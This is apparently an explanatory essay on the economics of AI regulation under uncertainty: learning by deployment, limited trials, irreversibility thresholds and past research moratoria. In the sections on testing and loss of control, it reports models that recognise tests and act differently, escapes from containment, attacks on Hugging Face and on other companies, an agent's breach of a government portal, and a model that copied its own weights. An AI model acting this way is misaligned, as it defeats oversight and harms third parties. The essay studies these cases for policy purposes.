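Attanasi and Montesano (2010) studied this proportional case in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* and found that evidence from development can lead to either more or less preservation. The agency in the example would clear the whole tract if it expected no evidence, but the chance to learn by clearing leads it to keep 36 percent for now. If biologists had a 50 percent chance of finding the answer on their own, and this were the only source of evidence, the agency would keep the whole tract. If clearing could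 also raise that chance in proportion to the area cleared, from 50 percent with no clearing to 100 percent with the whole tract cleared, the agency should clear 28 percent.

Preservation can also produce evidence. Graham-Tomasi pointed out that people often learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the case for preservation. Biologists, for example, can keep studying a forest only while it is standing.

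### Learning about AI by deploying it

Gans applied dependent learning to AI in a model with two periods. In each period a planner chooses what share of the possible uses of AI to allow. Full deployment brings a benefit b per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner's prior probability that AI is harmful is μ, and a benefit in the second period counts for δ times as much as one today. (In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, δ stood for damage.)

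If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the share x that she deploys. If no harm comes to light, she lowers her probability to

μ(1 − x)/[μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

Suppose first that she can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If she deploys it fully, she gets b − μd on average in the first period and then knows the truth. With probability 1 − μ it is safe, and she keeps it and gets b again. Otherwise she withdraws it and gets nothing. Full deployment is therefore worth

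b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff above, which also appears in the manuscript, gives a plus.

Let b be 1, d be 5 and δ be 0.9. A planner who expected to learn nothing would deploy AI only if μ were below 20 percent, but one who learns from deployment should deploy if μ is below 32 percent. At 30 percent, she loses 0.5 on average in the first period and gains 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in the second, so deployment is worth 0.13. With the misprinted sign, the limit would be 46 percent, and a planner with a prior of 40 percent would deploy at an expected loss of 0.46.

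In this case, deploying AI in half of its uses is worth −0.16, which is less than deploying it fully or not deploying it at all, because halving the deployment also halves the chance of discovering the harm.

### If the planner cannot withdraw it

The decision reverses if the planner can never withdraw AI once she has deployed it. With full deployment, she loses 0.5 on average in each period, or 0.95 in total after discounting. She will find out whether AI is harmful, but she can do nothing about it. No smaller deployment is worthwhile at a prior of 30 percent either, so the best choice is not to deploy.

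At lower priors, partial deployment can be best. As long as an uneventful first period would persuade the planner to deploy fully, deploying a share x is worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The last term is the gain from learning. It depends on the product of x, the chance that a real danger is revealed, and 1 − x, the share of uses from which the planner can still keep AI out. This product is largest when x is one half. With a prior of 22 percent, a planner who would otherwise never deploy AI should deploy it in 44 percent of uses. With a prior of 15 percent, a planner who would otherwise deploy it everywhere should stop at 73 percent.

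Above about 23 percent, she should not deploy at all. Gans's formula puts this limit at 27 percent because it requires only that an uneventful first period would lead to full deployment. Between 23 and 27 percent, that condition holds, but doing nothing is still worth more than deploying.

Gans compares learning by use with what he calls "lab learning", in which researchers may discover the harm without any deployment. The following table gives the best deployment in the first period for an optimist, who would deploy AI even if she expected to learn nothing, and for two pessimists, who would not. In this example, if the danger is real, lab researchers discover it half the time.

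| Source of evidence | Can AI be withdrawn? | Optimist (prior 15%) | Pessimist (prior 22%) | Pessimist (prior 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 73% | 44% | 0 |
| Laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When AI can be withdrawn, learning by use is a reason to deploy sooner, while laboratory learning does not affect whether to deploy today. When AI cannot be withdrawn, either kind of learning makes an optimist more cautious about deploying. Learning by use may make a pessimist more willing to deploy, but laboratory learning does not change her position.

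A planner without a laboratory gives up more to get her evidence, so her higher deployment in the table doesn't mean she is in a stronger position. At a prior of 30 percent, deploying reversible AI to learn about it is worth 0.13, whereas waiting for a laboratory that never misses a danger would be worth 0.63. The two options are equally good if the laboratory finds 54 percent of real dangers. The argument for deploying to learn therefore depends on how poor the alternative tests are.

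*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's work, challenges the 2023 call for a pause on the grounds that a pause is useful only if people learn about the harms while it lasts. If they can't, "unless you are really worried there is no other option but to push forward." In the example, the chance of harm needed to justify holding back is 32 percent if AI can be withdrawn and 23 percent if it cannot.

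Gans also finds that preparing to limit the damage, such as by investing in cybersecurity or in trusted archives that nobody can alter, makes learning by use less valuable because there is less harm to avoid. On balance, such preparation still favours deployment. In the example, halving d raises the limit on the prior from 32 to 56 percent.

### Limited trials

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends a more cautious approach than rapid deployment, with small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage, and ways to make adoption easier to reverse. His own model, however, gives little support to small experiments. With a 30 percent prior probability of harm, a trial in a tenth of uses lowers the payoff by 0.05 and, if nothing goes wrong, reduces the probability of harm only to 28 percent, which is still too high to justify deployment.

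Small trials work if the first users provide most of the evidence. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that they do. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to n people as a beta test, and the chance of an informative result is

(n/κ)^α,

where κ (kappa) is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a test on a quarter of that number already has an even chance of producing a result. Because the first few users add so much information, some testing is always worthwhile when immediate release is not, provided that setting up the test costs nothing.

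With Gans's numbers, the value of a trial depends heavily on how many users it takes to learn for certain whether the system is harmful. If a tenth of users is enough, the trial loses 0.05 and the later decision is worth 0.63, so the plan is worth 0.58, compared with 0.13 for full deployment. If certainty requires the whole population and α is 0.5, the best trial covers about 40 percent of users and is worth 0.20.

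The small trial would be worthwhile even if those users could never stop using the system. Any harm to them would continue, which lowers the value of the plan to 0.47, but everyone else would be spared. This assumes that the harm stays with the people in the trial, which is not true of every danger from AI. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the possibility that a release that is irreversible for its first users can still inform the decision about everyone else. They treat an irreversible release as a case in which the future has no weight, so a regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected costs and forbid the rest.

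### Who decides after the trial

Developers have their own reasons to run trials, since a harmful product may hurt them too. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, however, they release their systems too widely, skipping some trials that society would want and including too many users in the trials they do run. This happens because they bear only part of the harm and are more optimistic than the rest of society. Making them pay for the harm afterwards does not fully correct this, because an optimist expects to owe little. A tax on expected harm could work if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but a developer would pretend to be worried if that lowered its tax.

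Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure. The regulator first either allows full release or limits it to a set number of test users. After seeing the results, it decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. But the regulator must be able to see the results and enforce a withdrawal after people have begun to rely on the product.

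Financial regulators have worked in a similar way since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority let firms try new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have followed, and the European Union's AI Act provides for similar trials of AI. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. They report that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

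*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, wait, or pay for a small pilot that teaches its staff how to use the technology. The pilot is better than waiting if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, adds that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to a larger system. Even if they do, the firm learns whether AI suits its business and may learn nothing about harm to anyone else.

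### When a little learning makes things worse

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that the only way to deal with the risks of AI is "to ship product and learn." *Robust Technology Regulation*, by two economists at MIT, explains how this approach can go wrong even if the developer does learn. In its model, a firm and a regulator both gather evidence as the technology advances, but the firm gathers more and is more willing to take risks.

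Suppose the firm will continue as long as the chance of disaster is below 30 percent, while society would want it to stop if the chance is above 10 percent. The initial estimate is 35 percent. The firm would not start if it expected to learn nothing, but the prospect of learning may persuade it to try a first stage. If that passes without an accident, the firm might lower its estimate to 29 percent and try a second, then to 27 percent and try a third. Each step is reasonable given the firm's willingness to take risks, but society would want it to stop at each one.

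The paper calls this pattern "weak optimism" and shows that it is the worst kind of learning for an inadequately regulated firm. The firm develops a safe technology fully, but it also keeps developing a dangerous one until the disaster happens. The pattern is most likely where harm comes rarely but in a single large event, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because people would then see a long run of uneventful stages whether or not the technology is safe. The paper therefore favours a hard limit over taxes alone.

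### Choosing the reversible experiment

Doing less can also be an experiment. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) addressed people who doubted that human emissions cause global warming and wanted to wait for proof. In their model, the temperature rises either because of emissions or because of something else, such as the sun. While yearly emissions stay close to a certain level, the two explanations predict about the same yearly rise in temperature. A large rise or cut in emissions would distinguish them.

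Raising emissions and cutting them would be equally informative experiments, but only cutting them leaves governments free to act on the result. Governments can start emitting again if the gas proves harmless, but they cannot take it back out of the air if it proves harmful. Van Wijnbergen and Willems conclude that doubters should want to cut emissions too, and in some cases by more than people who are already convinced. Their paper cites an estimate that it takes about 15 years of data to distinguish the effect from ordinary variations in the weather. It leaves out what governments could not recover after an unnecessary cut, such as the money spent on equipment.

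The same approach could work for AI that people already use widely. A school district could remove chatbots from half its classrooms for a year and compare the results. It would learn about the harm from using chatbots without deploying them anywhere new, and it could put them back.

### What tests can find before release

How much developers can learn without releasing a system depends on the kind of harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work where a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as with many drugs and building materials. This condition holds for some of the most serious worries about AI. Testers can ask a model for help with a dangerous task, or have it attack a computer network built for the test, without giving outsiders access to the model.

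According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help, so some of the safeguards may have been unnecessary. But the developers acted before any harm occurred, which they could not have done if they had waited for evidence from use.

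Laboratory tests reveal less when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's summary lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that a test may mislead in either direction. A new social media algorithm may look harmless for a few weeks but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. An AI tutor may discourage students at first, because it makes their assignments too easy to fake, but later teach them better than a class could. A short trial with real users has some of the same weakness, and Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting the harm in the first period differ from the harm in the long run.

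A further difficulty is specific to AI. A model that recognizes a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Gans's numbers illustrate how much this can weaken a good result. If the prior probability of harm is 30 percent and a test catches four out of five harmful systems, a system that passes has an 8 percent chance of being harmful, well below the 20 percent at which deployment breaks even. But if half of the harmful systems the test should catch recognize it and behave well, the test catches only two in five. A system that passes then has a just over 20 percent chance of being harmful, which is too high to justify release. The testers would see the same clean result in both cases,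 so they would need to know how often harmful systems recognize the test to judge how much to rely on it.

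## When harm becomes permanent before the evidence is clear

When tests before release can miss a danger, convincing evidence may come only after people are using the system. Waiting for that evidence makes sense only if there will still be time to act on it. The option of acting later therefore has value only if

time to convincing evidence + time to decide + time for the measure to work < time until the harm is permanent.

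Suppose convincing evidence of a harm will take two years to gather, passing a law will take another two, and the law will need one more year to take effect. A government that waits for the evidence can still prevent a harm that becomes permanent after eight years. If the harm becomes permanent after four, the evidence will come too late, and the government has to decide based on what it knows today.

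For AI, these delays are often long compared with the pace of change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Even news of an incident can take months to reach the public, as in two cases from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google confirmed this on 18 September. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 24 September. A government can act sooner by requiring less proof, but more of its restrictions will then turn out to be unnecessary.

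Usually nobody knows the deadline either. Suppose the harm is equally likely to become permanent at any moment and takes 14 years on average. The chance that it becomes permanent within the five years the government needs is 1 − e^(−5/14), or 30 percent. Passing the law in six months instead of two years would lower that chance to 22 percent, so faster lawmaking makes waiting safer even if nobody learns more about the danger.

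### Three speeds

Harms differ in how soon they start, how fast they grow and how soon they become irreversible. The deadline for acting depends on when a harm becomes irreversible, although people tend to notice how fast it grows. A power cut can spread across a country in minutes, but engineers can usually restore the supply within days. A foreign mussel may be impossible to remove from a chain of lakes after its first few breeding seasons, even if it takes decades to spread through them.

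Early damage can therefore be a poor guide to which harm a government should deal with first. A fast harm might do 20 units of damage a year from the start, but stop completely whenever the government acts. A slow harm might do only 1 unit in its first year and grow by 3 percent a year, but become permanent after twelve months. If the government takes two years to respond and the discount rate is 5 percent, the fast harm's total damage has a present value of a little under 40. The slow harm has done only about 2 units of damage by then, but nobody can stop it, and the present value of its damage is 1/(0.05 − 0.03) = 50.

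### An illustrative decision rule

The chance of missing the deadline can go into a simple rule for deciding whether to restrict a technology before the evidence is in. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let

- p be the probability that the harm is real;
- h be the probability that a real harm, without a restriction, becomes permanent before the government can act on the evidence;
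- L be the loss if that happens;
- c be the cost of restricting the technology until the evidence arrives, mainly the benefits that people go without;
- s be the probability that the restriction stays in force after it turns out to be a false alarm;
- K be the further cost if it does.

The government should restrict now if

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × s × K.

Suppose p is 0.05, h is 0.3 and L is 1,000. The restriction then saves 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15 on average. Suppose also that c is 10 and K is 50. If s is 0.2, the restriction costs 10 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 50 = 19.5 on average, so the government should wait. If s is 0.05, it costs 12.4, so the government should restrict. The danger is the same in both cases, but a government that reliably lifts unnecessary restrictions can justify imposing them on weaker evidence. With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when s is about 0.1.

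These figures assume the restriction works perfectly. If it costs 12.4, it has to prevent over 82 percent of the expected loss to be worthwhile. A national restriction that left foreign developers free to cause the same harm might prevent much less.

| Assumptions | Expected saving | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 15 | 19.5 | Wait |
| s = 0.05 | 15 | 12.4 | Restrict |
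| s = 0.05, and the government can pass a law in six months (h = 0.22) | 11 | 12.4 | Wait |
| s = 0.05, and the restriction doubles the wait for evidence (c = 20) | 15 | 22.4 | Wait |
| s = 0.2, and the harm is slightly more likely (p = 0.07) | 21 | 19.3 | Restrict |

The doubled wait matters when evidence comes mainly from use, because a restriction then slows down the learning that would justify lifting it.

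The rule leaves out repairable damage. If the harm is real, there may be some damage to clean up even when the government acts in time. Suppose the cleanup costs 100 and an early restriction would have avoided it. That adds 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5 to the saving, for a total of 18.5, which is still less than 19.5.

### Guessed probabilities and unlimited losses

Nobody can measure p for a danger that has never occurred. In the example, the government should restrict if p is above 6.5 percent when s is 0.2, or above 4.1 percent when s is 0.05. Expert guesses of p can easily differ by more than the gap between those thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe.

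A government that goes by expected value can average its advisers' guesses. If half say 1 percent and half say 9 percent, p is 5 percent. But many people dislike not knowing the probability itself, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse official who gave the higher guess three-quarters of the weight would use 7 percent and restrict.

*Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) showed that ambiguity aversion matters in two ways in climate policy, because a policy can change the chance of a sudden shift in the climate and can also have different effects before and after the shift. Ambiguity aversion does not always favour restriction. The values of s and K are also guesses, and an official who gave extra weight to the worst of those guesses would be slower to restrict.

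A very large loss makes the guess about p even more important. If L is a million instead of a thousand and s is 0.2, the government should restrict whenever p is above about 1 in 15,000. No evidence could establish whether p is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

If L is infinite, the rule justifies any restriction that has some chance of preventing the loss, however large its finite downsides, and gives no way to rank such restrictions. It also rules out any restriction that makes the loss more likely, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. When L is extremely large, the decision depends mainly on whether the restriction raises or lowers the overall chance of catastrophe. Its other downsides can be ignored only if they are small by comparison, which may not be true of very advanced AI if delaying it would cause deaths.

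### AI harms sorted by reversibility

The three speeds combine differently in different AI harms.

| Harm | When it starts | How fast it grows | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of published or stolen model weights | When someone misuses a copy, perhaps months later | As copies spread and users remove safeguards | At publication or soon after a theft |
| A system acting outside its developer's control | Within hours | Within hours or days | Unknown, perhaps when copies run on machines the developer cannot reach |
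| Institutions that cannot work without AI | Over months | Over years | When too few people are left who can do or teach the work |

### Published and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. Hosting sites can delete theirs, which hinders casual users, but determined users can find the model elsewhere. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Theft has much the same result, though at first only the thief has a copy.

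Publishing a model's weights is immediately irreversible, but the harm may come later and may not be permanent. If the first serious misuse comes a year after publication, the evidence will be convincing but too late to reverse the decision. Any restriction on publishing weights therefore has to rely on tests done before release.

A developer can keep its options open by running the model on its own servers instead of publishing its weights, so that it can add safeguards or cut off access. But the report points out that published weights let researchers with little money study and adapt leading models, for example for minority languages, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

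The size of L depends on what people can already download. The report calls the extra danger from one more release its "marginal risk", and warns that small increases can add up. It also estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so one developer's decision not to publish may delay the spread of a dangerous ability rather than prevent it. The delay is still useful if people use it to prepare defences.

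### Systems outside their developer's control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause this.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called this the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario, although the immediate consequences were limited. The attack started and grew quickly, but it does not meet the report's stricter definition because it ended within days and did not become irreversible.

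California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it days later from Hugging Face. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. No court has tested these claims yet, but if the number of escapes is anywhere near right, there were many earlier chances to learn.

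A fast shutdown helps only once somebody knows that a system needs stopping. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed when another model escaped in September. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI can now halt the output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. In the July incident, however, that order would have come days too late. For incidents like that one, better monitoring would shorten the total delay far more than a faster switch would.

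Governments may hear about such incidents even later. Booth notes that California and New York require large developers to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A near miss below those limits could provide evidence before the harm is permanent.

An AI system's escape might become permanent if it copied itself to machines its developer could not reach, since a halt order would no longer stop it. In at least one laboratory study covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights to new servers. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not establish the limits of what current models can do.

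### Institutions that cannot work without AI

People can also lose control of AI without any system escaping. In what the report calls "passive" loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take charge themselves. This would probably start slowly, with little visible damage at first.

The report describes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. This suggests that skills can fade within months, though the doctors might recover them with practice. The loss becomes much harder to reverse once the doctors who could work unaided have retired and nobody is left to train their successors. If 5 percent of the remaining doctors with these skills leave each year and new staff never learn them, half will be gone after about 14 years. Because the decline is gradual, no year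 is obviously the last in which the hospital could go back to working without AI.

Services in healthcare, finance and education already depend on a small number of models from a few suppliers, so a single fault could affect all of them at once. The report adds that fixing a model already in use disrupts the work that depends on it. An institution that delays the repair will have more of its work interrupted.

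A hospital could keep its options open while still using AI by having some of its doctors read a share of scans unaided, so that they stay in practice and can teach others. Suppose this costs 1 instead of 10, with no further cost if it proves unnecessary. With h and L as before, the measure is worthwhile if p is above about 0.3 percent.

### Thresholds that people find by crossing them

Dependence on AI may have a point of no return that nobody can locate in advance. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where warming beyond some unknown level could cause abrupt and irreversible changes. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who learns about such a threshold by watching how the climate responds as temperatures rise. If the temperature reaches a new high and nothing happens, she learns that the threshold is higher still, but she can find out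 exactly where it is only by crossing it.

Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a threshold lies within the next three degrees of warming, with every point in that range equally likely. The first half-degree then has a 1 in 12 chance of crossing it. After three safe half-degrees, the policymaker can be more confident that the range contains no threshold, because the probability of one has fallen to 1 in 3. But the chance of crossing a threshold in the next half-degree has risen to 1 in 9, because any threshold in the range must lie in the remaining 1.5 degrees.

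In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI is either harmful or harmless, so each year without harm makes further adoption safer. If harm instead begins at an unknown threshold, a year without harm shows only that it is safe to stay at the present level. Years of harmless use are good evidence about today's chatbots, but much weaker evidence about systems with new abilities. The risk rises in the example because the threshold is assumed equally likely to lie anywhere. If it were most likely to come early, the risk of the next step could fall.

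In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), put the increase in the near-term tax at up to 45 percent. The loss from tipping in their model depends on how the policymaker responds afterward. L in the decision rule likewise depends on what people could still do after the harm became permanent. Lemoine's summary, *Optimal Policy in a Tipping Climate*, adds that different kinds of tipping call for qualitatively different policies beforehand.

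People may also cross a threshold without noticing. In Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2024), passing the unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely but does not cause it immediately. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people have already passed it, and that a catastrophe would then have a 10 percent chance of happening each year. Five years without a catastrophe would lower the probability that they have passed it only from 50 to 37 percent. If they continue the risky activity during those years, they also add new danger that has not had time to show. This is a reason to pause between steps for about as long as the harm would take to appear.

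### Not knowing whether a change is permanent

Sometimes people do not know whether a step is irreversible. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, analysed a development that will turn out to be either freely reversible or permanent. The best amount to develop now lies between the amount that would be best if the development were known to be reversible and the amount that would be best if it were known to be permanent, and it falls as the probability of permanence rises.

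For example, suppose a government that moves n of its offices to an AI system gains 10n − n²/2 this year. Ten offices would be best for this year alone. Next year it will learn whether the system does harm, which has a probability of one half. If the system is harmless, the number of offices moved this year makes no difference to next year's result. If it is harmful and the offices cannot switch back, the government loses n²/2. Let q be the probability that they cannot switch back. The best number to move now is

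n = 10/(1 + q/2),

which is ten if q is 0, eight if q is 0.5, and between six and seven if q is 1.

Mäler concludes that people should be cautious when they are unsure whether a change is reversible. The result is also a reason not to treat every possibly permanent step as certainly permanent, since eight offices is more than six or seven. It assumes that holding back does no lasting harm.

Mäler found, as Salanié and Treich did later, that when people can pay to reverse a change, the prospect of learning can favour doing either more or less now. The cost of reversal limits the loss from bad news, so very bad news may be no worse than moderately bad news.

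The government in the example could also learn about q before it commits. It could switch off the AI in one office for a week and see whether the staff can still do their jobs. If they struggle after a few months of using the AI, the government should expect them to struggle more after a few years.

### Deciding before the evidence is conclusive

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two approaches that may ease the evidence dilemma. In one, companies or governments decide in advance what measures will take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. In the other, developers have to provide evidence that a new model is safe before they release it.

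Agreeing on a measure in advance removes most of the time needed to decide. In the earlier example, it would shorten the government's delay from five years to three and lower h from 30 to 19 percent. An immediate restriction would then save only 9.7 on average, less than its cost even when s is 0.05, so waiting would be better. Requiring proof of safety, by contrast, is a restriction from the start. Society incurs c immediately, but any danger that tests can detect is caught before anyone outside the company can use the model.

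*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addresses the same dilemma and argues that gathering evidence complements other policies. Some of those policies need not regulate AI companies directly. Encouraging insurance, for instance, could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Insurance would do little, however, about a loss too large for any insurer to cover.

Companies have already adopted some conditional commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such commitments are voluntary. The report concludes that managing a possible loss of control could require substantial preparation while its likelihood and timing are still unclear, though it makes no policy recommendations.

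A trigger helps only if it goes off before the deadline. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but such a trigger would miss the improvements developers can now make by giving a model more computing power while it is in use. Abilities are a more direct measure of danger, but according to the report, it is difficult to say what level would justify mandatory measures against loss of control. It may also be hard to tell when a model has reached that level, because abilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands. A cautious government would therefore set the trigger well below the point where it expects danger. This would cause more false alarms, so the government would need to be good at lifting restrictions that prove unnecessary.

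## Whether temporary restrictions get lifted

A trigger set low enough to be safe will sometimes lead to unnecessary restrictions, so the case for acting early depends on those restrictions being lifted afterwards. In the invented example of the decision rule, restricting was the better choice if an unnecessary restriction had a 5 percent chance of staying in force, but the worse choice at 20 percent. Nobody has measured the real chance, but we can compare several well-known halts, three in biology and the rest in AI during 2026.

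### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics and those that would add DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated a danger.

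The full halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still barred a few. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. Berg later recalled that scientists around the world had observed the moratorium.

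Hardly any new evidence about the danger arrived during the halt, partly because the letter asked people not to do the experiments that could have supplied it. In the late 1970s, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* under the strictest containment. They found that the altered bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH had begun to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s the strict rules no longer applied to most experiments.

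The moratorium on recombinant DNA research delayed a small field by a few months, but the rules that replaced it could be more burdensome. According to Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory in 1978 to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the American rules required a level of containment that Harvard did not have. Those rules still exist but are now much less strict.

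### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function experiments make a virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to find out how a natural strain might become so. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year.

The US government began a pause of its own in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. The government stopped new funding for work that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The accidents showed that good laboratories make mistakes, but not how likely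 these particular experiments were to start a pandemic or how useful their results would be.

The government had said that the pause would last until it adopted a new policy, so ending it depended on a decision rather than a finding about the danger. A consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, wrote an assessment of the risks and benefits, about a thousand pages long. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, but it was December 2017 before the health department adopted a review procedure for such experiments and the NIH lifted the pause. Half of the pause's 38 months therefore came after the advisers had finished, when the government was no longer waiting for evidence.

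The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH let roughly half of them resume early. The others lost up to three years, and nobody can say what they would have found. Laboratories with other funding could continue throughout. In May 2025, President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so a restriction that has been lifted may return.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

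The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. No law imposed this halt. In June 1999, five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling these products and tracing them through the food chain. After the mad cow disease crisis, the public was suspicious of official assurances about food, but no study had shown that the crops already on sale harmed anyone who ate them.

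In the meantime, the British government ran trials on more than 200 fields and published the results in 2003. Fields of herbicide-tolerant sugar beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, while fields of herbicide-tolerant maize had more. The researchers attributed these differences to how farmers used herbicides on the crops, not to the genetic modification itself.

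The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a type of sweet maize for sale as food. The halt was then over by its own terms. In 2006, after complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

Imports resumed, but cultivation hardly changed. The Commission approved a potato for industrial starch in 2010, its maker stopped selling it in Europe two years later, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. A 2015 law then allowed each government to ban the growing of approved crops, and 17 countries used it to ban them throughout their territory. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt.

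### The sugar-beet study

Matty Demont, Justus Wesseler and Eric Tollens (2004), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, used real-options theory to ask whether the EU had been right to hold back the crop. A farmer who grows herbicide-tolerant beet can save by killing the weeds with a single broad weedkiller. These savings are reversible, since the farmer can go back to ordinary seed, but some of the harm might not be, for instance if the new gene spread to wild beet or the weeds became resistant.

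The study turned the Dixit–Pindyck hurdle round. The usual calculation starts with an irreversible cost and finds how large the benefits must be before it is worth paying. Demont and his colleagues started with the benefits and found the largest irreversible cost that society should accept:

largest acceptable irreversible cost = reversible benefits ÷ hurdle + irreversible benefits.

The irreversible benefits include the lasting effects of using less weedkiller. The study put the reversible benefits that the EU gave up at about €169 million a year, or a little over €1 for each of the roughly 150 million households in the EU at the time. The hurdle lowers the figure (a hurdle of 1.2, say, would reduce the total to €141 million), and the irreversible benefits raise it slightly. The study concluded that the halt was right if the average household would pay at least about €1 a year to avoid the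 possible irreversible harm.

That is not much money, and many Europeans disliked these crops enough that they might well have paid it. But the study calculated only the break-even point, not what Europeans would pay, so it did not establish whether the EU was above or below that point.

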